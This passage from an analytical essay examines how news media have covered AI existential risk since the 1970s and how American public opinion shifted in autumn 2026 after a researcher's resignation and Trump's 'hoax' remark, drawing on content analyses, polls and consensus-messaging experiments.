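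The BBC filmed a debate on Lighthill's report at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill faced Donald Michie of Edinburgh, John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", and the psychologist Richard Gregory. Viewers saw well-qualified people disagree, partly over whether Lighthill, an outsider, had understood the field. They argued about whether AI could work, not whether it was dangerous, and the people who had to decide were research funders. British support for AI shrank afterwards, though historians disagree about how much of this was Lighthill's doing.

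In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT argued on moral grounds that nobody should give a computer certain jobs, such as judging a defendant, however well it did them. Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary knew it was only a program, but still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum was appalled that some psychiatrists wanted to automate therapy. McCarthy called the book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review. In May 1977 the *New York Times* fairly described the wider quarrel as one between experts over whether computers could reason and whether they should. Weizenbaum's objection was about values, so no test of a computer could have answered it.

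Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, reached many more people in April 2000 with an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He feared that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines might one day copy themselves beyond anyone's control, and wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. The *Washington Post* called the essay "a preview of extinction", and the *New York Times* stressed that the warning came from inside the technology industry. In Germany, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* printed a translation and ran a long debate about it. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had imagined technology advancing while society stayed the same, when in practice laws, markets and habits change with it. No organised movement against AI followed the essay.

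Hugo de Garis, who built experimental "artificial brains", predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that this kind of quarrel would eventually divide the world. An "artilect" is an artificial intellect far beyond any human one. "Cosmists", who think building artilects is humanity's destiny, would argue with "Terrans", who think it too dangerous. De Garis, who sided mostly with the Cosmists, expected the argument to begin among researchers and spread as household machines became noticeably cleverer each year. Because the Terrans would have to strike before the artilects grew too strong to stop, he expected a war late in the 21st century that would kill billions of people.

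De Garis was right that the public would join in once people had capable machines at home. But by 2025 there was no sign of two large opposing camps. Few people outside the technology industry saw superintelligence as a destiny to pursue, and majorities in polls tended to favor caution. De Garis also assumed that both sides would agree that researchers could build artilects, but much of the dispute is about whether advanced AI is near or possible with current methods. His forecast of a war can't be checked for decades.

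### Bostrom and the first open letter

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a dense academic book about how a machine much smarter than people might escape human control. Its ideas reached the news largely through celebrities such as Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was an AI researcher. Musk told his Twitter followers that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and in December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Many AI researchers were annoyed, and in 2015 Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

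In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new American nonprofit, published an open letter asking for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Thomas Dietterich, who later refused to take Katja Grace's survey. The letter didn't mention extinction, but the technology site CNET reported that experts had signed "to protect mankind from machines". Readers would have concluded that the field was frightened, though the researchers who signed had agreed only on a research programme.

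The press may also have mixed up campaigns about existential risk from AI with campaigns against autonomous weapons. Anthis and colleagues used software to group related words in 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024. One group, which they labelled "X-risk Campaigns", contained "doomsday" but also "autonomous weapons" and "campaign to stop". Opponents of autonomous weapons mostly worry about what armies will do with obedient machines, rather than about machines that disobey.

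### The statements of 2023 and 2025

Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a second letter, asking every laboratory to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 1,000 people had signed when it appeared, including Yoshua Bengio and Musk, and the total later passed 30,000, but no leading laboratory paused. Early versions of the list included forged names, among them Yann LeCun's. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors objected that the letter ignored the harm companies were already doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *Time* that a pause was far too little, and a Fox News reporter then asked the White House press secretary about his prediction that everyone on Earth would die.

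In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Later that month, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it when it was published. Hinton and Bengio were listed first, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The *New York Times* headline attributed the warning to "industry leaders", which was accurate but made it easier to dismiss as a company message. Kayser-Bril (2026) goes further in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, crediting the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, although an independent nonprofit had issued it.

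In June, at a public debate in Toronto, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research posed an existential threat, while LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it did not. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark both before and after the debate. In July, BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, published an opposing letter with more than 1,300 signatures that called AI a force for good rather than a threat to humanity.

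In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. Within about a week, according to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from left and right. Many news reports led with Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, who had also signed. Because researchers disagree so much, the requirement for scientific consensus alone would keep the ban in place for a long time.

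Critics such as the policy analyst Dean Ball said the signatories hadn't explained how anyone would enforce a ban. The writer Scott Alexander replied that agreeing on a goal gives people a reason to work out the details. The Center for AI Safety sees the range of signatories as a sign that opinion was changing. It also cites a poll released with the statement, in which about two in three American adults opposed creating superintelligence, at least until it was proven safe. The poll is better evidence of opinion than the signatures, because anyone could sign and the organisers wanted as many names as possible.

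### Which risks the news covers

Open letters are rare, so most AI news appears on days without one. Researchers study this ordinary coverage through *content analysis*, sorting a large set of articles by fixed rules and counting the results. People used to do all the sorting, but recent studies mostly use a language model and check a sample by hand.

The most direct count of extinction coverage comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o model found that 16,312 of them reported some harm or danger from AI, and sorted what each one reported:

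| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in fewer than 3% of all the AI articles in the collection. The figures are approximate because the model scored only 0.60 when checked against human coders, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms, though the team kept only the categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the cases. Most articles were also behind paywalls or missing, so the sample leans towards free news sites.

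*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, examined 12,385 articles reporting harm in six countries over the same period. In the United States, 20% of the articles covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. That looks much higher than the previous figure, but the category also includes ordinary unreliability, such as a chatbot that breaks its own rules. The model did much better on this simpler set of categories, scoring 0.90.

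American outlets on the left and right emphasised different dangers, even though party leaders had not yet taken clear sides on AI. In outlets that the website Media Bias Fact Check rates as right-leaning, 43% of articles reporting harm covered deliberate misuse, often the fear that officials or companies would use AI to suppress conservative opinions. In left-leaning outlets the figure was 36%, and the feared misuse was more often by far-right groups. When they wrote about safety, right-leaning outlets focused on catastrophe and extinction, while left-leaning ones focused on systems that don't work properly.

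Other studies also find that everyday subjects dominate coverage. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) finds that the *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal* wrote most often about social and economic effects. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, examines 300 articles from three American newspapers and identifies eight main themes, including an investment boom or bubble, misuse, and the effects on work and the environment.

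Fewer studies extend into 2025. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles for ones containing both an AI term and a word such as "danger" or "fear". Their share rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Some of these articles are about AI and an unrelated risk, so the trend is more reliable than the level. When software matched the sample's main topics to a standard list of AI risks, system safety received a weight of zero because no topic resembled it closely enough to count. The *Journal* did cover the subject, and one headline in the sample was about Hinton's fear of human extinction.

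### Is AI news unusually gloomy?

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* is by a critic who had written a book on the backlash against social media companies and found the panic about AI far more extreme.

For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) had two language models write a one-sentence moral for each of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American morals were more often about risk, greed and bias, and less often about progress or cooperation. But North American journalists were gloomier than journalists elsewhere about other news too, and they were somewhat less gloomy about AI than about other news. The models also rated 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI, and about 41% of the North American ones were negative, compared with 33%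 of North American articles about AI.

North American articles were 15 points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for negative tone. This adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because an article warning that AI is dangerous is negative partly because of the warning. The comparison with other news doesn't have this problem.

Coverage became more wary after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, found that the share of AI articles containing language of danger or risk rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" without saying what the risks were, so readers could take the phrase to mean anything from a biased hiring program to human extinction.

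### Who gets quoted

*OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-monitoring company CARMA, examined 12,000 articles from 2025 and found that chief executives made up 43% of the main groups of commentators. Among AI company leaders, OpenAI's Sam Altman had 33% of the coverage and Musk had 27%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who talks more about safety than most of his rivals, had 4%.

The clearest evidence that sources matter is older than its publication date suggests. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had graduate students code 208 articles about AI from the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, all from the year to June 2022, before ChatGPT. About three-quarters cited someone from a company, but only eight articles cited an activist. The tone depended heavily on whether the people cited had a stake in the product, either because they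 were selling it or because they had developed it at a university:

| People cited | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 12% | 71% |

Some of this difference comes from the choice of story, because a reporter writing about a new product calls the company and one investigating wrongful arrests calls a defence lawyer. Still, a reader who saw only product stories would have had a much more favourable picture of the same technology. Former employees appeared in 32 articles, most of which emphasised drawbacks, so the press was using them as critics well before Hinton or Jacob Coxon resigned.

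Industry was already prominent in AI coverage by 2018, when the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of coverage in six British outlets and found that most articles were tied to industry concerns. The institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* adds that a third of the articles were based on industry sources, nearly twice as many as were based on academics, and that 12% mentioned Musk. Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Reporters tended to call company staff "experts" and to present academics and campaigners as sceptics.

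Critics usually infer from such figures that companies get free advertising. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes from a review of research that reporters often take claims about the technology at face value. But Vicsek and colleagues found that disappointment with AI was more common than hype, and that *New York Times* journalists often added their own criticism when they had quoted only interested parties. Industry leaders have also disagreed publicly about extinction since 2023, so counting employers doesn't reveal whether readers heard reassurance or alarm.

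A different bias, treating AI as inevitable, may help companies more. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that all three presented AI's arrival as inevitable and its outcome as uncertain, and often compared it with nuclear weapons. Magalhães thinks this coverage served the large technology companies by giving too little space to people who want to resist AI altogether. If he is right, readers heard much less about whether AI had to be built than about whether it would turn out well.

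### Does extinction crowd out other harms?

Kayser-Bril argues that talk of extinction is a deliberate distraction. He contrasts AI companies, which point to future harm, with tobacco companies, which asked for more evidence of present harm. He notes that a 2021 European Commission document did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI, but that in September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech. Soon afterwards, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act, then under negotiation.

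This shows that the warning quickly reached the top of European politics, but not that it drew attention away from other harms. Those harms seem to have kept most of the attention, since Allaham and colleagues found about seven articles on societal risks and between four and five on legal risks for every one on existential risk. A few alarming articles might still have distracted readers, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this possibility by experiment in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

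A topic's share of coverage can fall even as the number of articles about it rises. If a newspaper publishes 50 articles on bias and 10 on extinction one year, then 60 on bias and 40 on extinction the next, the share about bias falls from 83% to 60%. To show that coverage of extinction crowded out coverage of other harms, researchers would have to find that the number of articles on those harms fell, or grew more slowly than it otherwise would have.

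### Has the coverage matched the real division?

Before 2023 the leading American newspapers rarely covered the dispute over human-level AI. Vicsek and colleagues found that the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared in them in 2021 and 2022, and usually only when someone was criticising the terms. Yet surveys by Grace's team in 2016 and 2022 had already found that the median researcher gave about a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This was surely newsworthy, but few readers would have known about it.

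Since then, by one measure, coverage of existential risk has been roughly in proportion to researchers' concern about it. About 7% of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues questioned named existential risk, alignment or control as their greatest worry, and about 7% of articles reporting harm mentioned existential risk. But each researcher could name only one worry, while an article could mention several risks, so the press may still have covered existential risk too little.

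Journalists probably err more in how they present the dispute than in how much attention they give it. Letters need signatories and debates need two sides, so both favour people with firm positions. Hinton and LeCun do disagree, but neither is typical of the field. Many researchers expect AI to do more good than harm and think catastrophe is unlikely, but not unlikely enough to ignore. That position doesn't suit a televised argument, and if the people who hold it rarely appear, the public will think the field is more sharply divided into two camps than it is.

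That remains a guess, because none of these studies recorded what the quoted experts believed. A better study would take a random sample of articles, broadcasts and widely shared posts about advanced AI from 2014 onwards, including those behind paywalls. For each person quoted, human coders would record the employer, any financial interest, and the person's position on three questions: whether advanced AI is near, whether people could control it, and how likely a catastrophe is. The study could then compare those positions with AI researchers' answers to the same questions in a survey from the same year, and weight each item by the size of its audience. Much of the material already exists. JRC (2025), a report from the European Commission's research centre, covers 293,729 mainstream European articles on generative AI from January 2022 to July 2025.

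Researchers could test for crowding out by counting articles on discrimination, privacy and jobs each day for several weeks before and after the statements of March 2023, May 2023 and October 2025. They would have to account for other news, since a large data breach in the same week could hide a fall in this coverage. To find out whether coverage of the statements misled anyone, pollsters would need to ask the public, before and after each one, what share of AI researchers they think expect a catastrophe.

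## Autumn 2026: did a researcher's resignation or party leaders move opinion?

In September 2026, Americans heard opposite messages about AI within a week. On the 8th, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. On the 14th, Donald Trump called the fear that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax". If people respond to experts or to the amount of news coverage, worry should have risen in both parties. Republicans should instead have grown less worried after the 14th if people follow party leaders. Pollsters were already asking Americans about AI every few months, but few asked the same question shortly before and after that week.

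### The order of events

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September, writing that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon criticised the companies' safety work as too weak for the pressure they were under, not as fake. Coxon said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

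The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. That was more than twice the 5% median in Grace's 2023 survey, even though the survey's question set no ten-year limit and included outcomes short of extinction. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to find a plan for controlling superintelligence.

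CBS, the BBC, the *Guardian* and Axios all reported Hubinger's post, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). *AI #185*, a weekly roundup on the forum LessWrong, says people had already begun to admit they thought AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon turned this "cascade into an avalanche". In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Several AI industry leaders also called for slower development.

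Trump called AI risks a "hoax" on 14 September (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026). Two days later, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen saying "we need to pump the brakes" until there were rules. By early October Trump had hosted a summit of technology executives, argued that AI companies should "self-regulate" and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence".

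David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit that autumn and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The polls below were all taken before the firings, so they cannot measure any effect the firings had.

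### How many people noticed

Coxon's most-seen post got 24 million views, but that figure counts appearances on screens worldwide, so it is a poor measure of how many Americans read or believed the post.

Survey questions about exposure are more useful. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 83% of Americans surveyed on 1–5 October said they were hearing news about AI. Of those who actively follow the news, 71% were hearing negative stories, compared with 60% of those who don't. But most people were already hearing about AI before Coxon resigned. In June and July, 76% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, that they had heard at least a moderate amount about it. The two surveys asked different questions, so the 7-point difference does not measure the September surge.

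Americans were much less familiar with the people in the story than with its subject. In early October, 83% did not know enough about Dario Amodei, who runs the company Coxon had just left, to have an opinion of him, and 65% did not know enough about OpenAI's Sam Altman. Many people may have learned that someone inside an AI company had given a frightening warning without remembering who it was or how many colleagues agreed.

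### The same question, asked twice

Comparing answers to different poll questions is usually a mistake. In October 2025, a YouGov poll found that 53% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. In mid-September 2026, a Politico poll found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of this. Someone who thinks an event has a one-in-ten chance could well call it both unlikely and a moderate risk, so the ten-point difference may come entirely from the wording.

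To measure a change, the same pollster has to ask the same question twice. Four series come closest:

| Pollster and question | Earlier | Later | Does the pair span 8 September? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in your daily life | March 2026: almost the same | September 2026: 53% | Yes |
| Navigator: favourable view of AI | September 2026: 42% | 1–5 October 2026: 46% | Unclear |
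| Annenberg: AI's effect on the US will be negative | February–March 2026: 42% | June–July 2026: 39% | No, both earlier |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 2025: 31% | 2026: 39% | No, both earlier |

Only the Quinnipiac pair clearly has one poll from before the resignation and one from after it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good, and describes this as "little changed" since March. Three weeks of warnings had not noticeably worsened people's expectations of AI in their daily lives.

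But this is a poor test of whether they had become more afraid of extinction. A person who finds a chatbot useful at work can still believe its successors might kill everyone. The polls were six months apart, so opinion could have worsened in mid-September and recovered by the end of the month, or improved over the summer and then fallen back. Opposite shifts in the two parties could also have cancelled each other out.

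Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more rigorous but ends too early. Annenberg drew its panel at random and questioned the same 1,241 people in both waves. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell by 2.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so opinion may not have moved at all. A similar survey could also miss a real change of nearly 5 points in September, equivalent to roughly 13 million American adults.

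In the same panel, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in four months, for reasons unrelated to Coxon. Opinion on one part of the AI debate can therefore move by 12 points without a famous resignation, so a rise in worry that autumn would not by itself show that the resignation caused it.

In Gallup's polling, too, opinion of AI had worsened before September. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in a poll that Gallup (2026) published before Coxon resigned.

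### Polls with no earlier wave

Several other polls came out within three weeks of the resignation. None has an earlier wave to compare with, so they can't show whether opinion changed, even though their results look like reactions to the resignation.

The best-known poll result is Quinnipiac's finding that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. It is unclear what the figure would have been in August, so the result doesn't show whether opinion changed. Asked which worried them more, respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity over AI agents doing harm on their own by 52% to 33%. Coxon and Hubinger had warned mainly about losing control of AI itself, so most Americans evidently did not rank the risks as they did.

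The Politico poll received wide attention too. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) said it came "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". The timing is right, but readers could easily conclude that the warnings caused the result. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which also describes opinion at one moment.

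### Was the alarm already fading in October?

Navigator, which produces polling for progressive politicians and campaigners, found that Americans' views of AI had improved. In September, 42% viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. By 1–5 October, the figures were 46% and 45%. Net favourability (favourable minus unfavourable) rose from −9 to +1.

This could be what Mazur predicted, with opposition rising during a burst of coverage and then receding. Two of the groups that Navigator singled out do show a dip and a recovery:

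| Net favourability of AI | December 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +17 | −1 | +15 |
| Men aged 55 and over | +10 | −10 | +12 |

However, Navigator's October report gives only the month of the earlier poll, so the numbers support two readings. If the September interviews took place after the 8th, they may have been done when alarm was at its height, and the October ones as it declined. If the September interviews took place in the first week of the month, AI became more popular while warnings about it filled the news, the opposite of what Mazur would expect.

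The change may also be smaller than it looks. Net favourability can differ by about 8 points by chance between two simple random samples of 1,000 people, and pollsters weight their samples, which makes real polls less precise. A 10-point rise is only just large enough to take seriously. Older men are a small part of any national sample, and Navigator presumably highlighted them because their answers had changed so much.

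Most people were still hearing about AI in early October, and a third were hearing an equal mix of good and bad. Opinion could have improved because the content of the stories changed, even if there were no fewer of them. Weekly use of AI had also risen 7 points since December, to 56%. I find it hard to read the October figures as evidence that alarm in particular was fading, since Navigator asked whether people liked AI, not whether they feared it.

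Party loyalty may explain part of the increase. Republicans' net rating rose by 16 points between the two polls, while Trump was telling them that the fears were a hoax and the companies could regulate themselves. But if Republicans make up about two-fifths of the sample, everyone else's net rating must have risen by about 6 points to produce the national increase of 10. Republicans' rating was also still slightly lower than in December, so Trump may have reassured them after a bad month without making them like AI more than before.

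### The parties were moving apart before Trump spoke

In the Pew Research Center's early surveys on AI, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. By June 2025 the gap had closed. Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. By June 2026, three months before Trump called the danger a hoax, Democrats had become the more worried party, with 56% more concerned than excited, compared with 49% of Republicans.

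Other questions show the same reversal or a gap in the same direction. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found Republicans more likely than Democrats to trust AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, in the same month, Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI effectively. This second result may have little to do with AI, because voters generally trust the government less when the other party runs it, and Trump had been president since January 2025.

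Some surveys found hardly any difference in concern about AI between political groups. Clearer Thinking, a group that makes tools for better reasoning, found in October 2025 that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey found in July 2026 that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Those figures include people who see only some risk, so the two parties could still differ greatly in how frightened they are.

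Annenberg's two waves allow the best comparison over time, because both parties answered identical questions:

| Annenberg question | Democrats, Feb–Mar → June–July | Republicans, Feb–Mar → June–July | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 45% → 41% | 38% → 36% | 7 → 5 points |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% → 80% | 53% → 58% | 24 → 22 points |
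| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57% → 69% | 39% → 54% | 18 → 15 points |

In the summer of 2026, Democrats were more critical of AI than Republicans, but on each question the two parties moved in the same direction, and the gaps between them, if anything, narrowed.

The September figures look much more partisan. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll of 18–21 September, days after Trump's remark, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 24 points, compared with the 7 points that Pew and Annenberg had found on their general questions earlier in the year.

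The nearest earlier YouGov question, from early 2026, asked about the danger that "a technology" would end the human race. This concerned 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. That 9-point gap is not directly comparable with the 24-point gap in September, because the earlier question also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, while the later one covers every risk from AI, including lost jobs. Counting only the strongest answer, "very serious", could exaggerate party differences, but a similar count in Annenberg's summer wave showed only a small one, with 22% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans expecting a "very negative" effect. The September gap may therefore be partly new, but only an earlier wave of the identical question could confirm it.

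YouGov did repeat one question about extinction, though over three years rather than a few weeks. In November 2023, for example, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were that AI might cause the end of the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the answers by political outlook:

| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
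|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

All of the divergence comes from liberals. Conservatives' answers have hardly changed since 2023, when 45% were worried. If they had been following Trump, some of that 45% should have stopped worrying. Merkley and Stecula found that Republicans turned against climate science partly in reaction to Democrats. Similarly, liberals may be becoming warier of AI because Trump and his allies in the technology industry promote it. They could also have changed their views for reasons unrelated to either party, such as what they read about AI or saw at work.

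### Was Trump's remark a clear cue?

In Zaller's model, voters follow a party message only if it reaches them and they can tell which side it favours. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, suggests that many Republicans had received no such message. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% were not sure. Asked whether Trump cared more about innovation or safety, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% didn't know.

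When respondents chose their own priority, Democrats favored safety over innovation by 80% to 10%, and Republicans did by 73% to 18%. The interviews took place a day or two after the "hoax" remark, too soon for it to spread fully. Still, a president would normally need to repeat himself to change his party's mind on a subject where most of its members disagree with him.

Trump's message on AI varied. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026). A loyal Republican could conclude from these statements that AI is harmless, that it needs some control, or that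 other countries are the problem.

Voters had not clearly linked AI to either party by early October. When Navigator asked whom they trusted on AI, 32% chose the Democrats and 23% chose Trump and the Republicans, but 44% trusted neither or were unsure. That share was only 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. Most people had also heard little or nothing about Trump's move to rename AI.

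Earlier signals from party leaders may still have influenced opinion. Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025 and then generally sided with companies against state regulation. Attentive voters could have learned from these decisions which party was friendlier to the industry. That would help explain why the gap Pew found appeared before September, but confirming it would require evidence that the voters who changed their views were the ones who knew about the decisions.

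### What the resignation can explain

Coxon's resignation clearly got people talking about extinction, but it is much harder to show that the resignation made more people fear it. Only one pair of polls was definitely taken before and after the resignation. It showed no change, but the question was not about extinction. The polls with the most striking results have no earlier poll to compare them with.

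Several other things could have moved opinion in the same weeks. Just before the resignation, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #80* reported that Iranian and Chinese hackers were using AI to launch far more attacks, some of them on critical infrastructure in the United States and Britain. Companies kept releasing more capable models. Candidates and super PACs were campaigning for the congressional elections of 3 November. People also had older worries. In March, 70% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would probably reduce the number of jobs.

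Some of the other events may have been consequences of the resignation. Hubinger was replying to Coxon, and Trump was dismissing fears that the two of them had just put on the front page. If a voter became worried after hearing Hubinger on the news, the resignation contributed to that worry. Excluding every later event would therefore understate Coxon's effect, but crediting him with all of that month's worry would overstate it.

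Britain offers a partial check, because it has no Trump-led party and had no national election that autumn. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings. A rise in worry in both countries would count against an explanation based only on American party politics. But if Britons' worry had been growing for months, as Americans' had in Gallup's figures, the rise would not show whether Coxon had any effect.

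### The data that would decide it

Only interviews conducted between 8 and 14 September can separate the effect of the resignation from the effect of Trump's response. Some online pollsters interview people every day, so the data may exist. If concern rose among both Republicans and Democrats in those six days, then fell among Republicans after the 14th while holding steady among Democrats, that would be good evidence that the warning moved people first and that Republicans then followed their leader. If only Democrats became more worried from the 8th, their existing distrust of the industry would be a better explanation.

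The October news offers a useful test of Mazur's claim for the weeks after that. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) covered a White House accord with six AI companies on 13 October and, two weeks later, fears of a "hackpocalypse" from AI-driven attacks. Coverage of extinction could easily have declined while coverage of AI as a whole did not. Researchers would need daily counts of both, along with a poll question about extinction whose wording stayed the same. Repeating Quinnipiac's question about human survival in a quiet month would show whether 73% was a temporary peak or Americans' usual view.

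The Annenberg panel could best test whether the resignation moved opinion, because it had already recorded the same people's views beforehand. Its next survey could ask them whether they had heard of the warning. If, for example, worry had risen by 8 points among those who had and by 6 points among those who hadn't, the warning would probably account for about 2 of the 8 points, and something that reached everyone would account for the rest. The comparison could still mislead, because people who follow AI news also hear about hackers and new models, and some of those who missed the story will have talked to a friend who saw it.

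## Experiments: does hearing experts disagree change what people believe?

Polls could not show whether Jacob Coxon's resignation changed many minds, because too much else happened in the same weeks. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who sees a message. Researchers have run many of these experiments on climate change but far fewer on AI, and most of the AI experiments test the effect of warnings rather than disagreement.

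### Telling people that scientists agree

Most early tests of consensus messages took place in the United States. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports a much broader test of 10,527 people, recruited online and randomly divided into three groups of about 3,500. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The second group read the same message, plus a statement that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis. The third read a control message.

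The table compares the group that saw only the 97% figure with the control group. Effects are in standard deviations, which allow comparison between questions with different scales.

| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message |
|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

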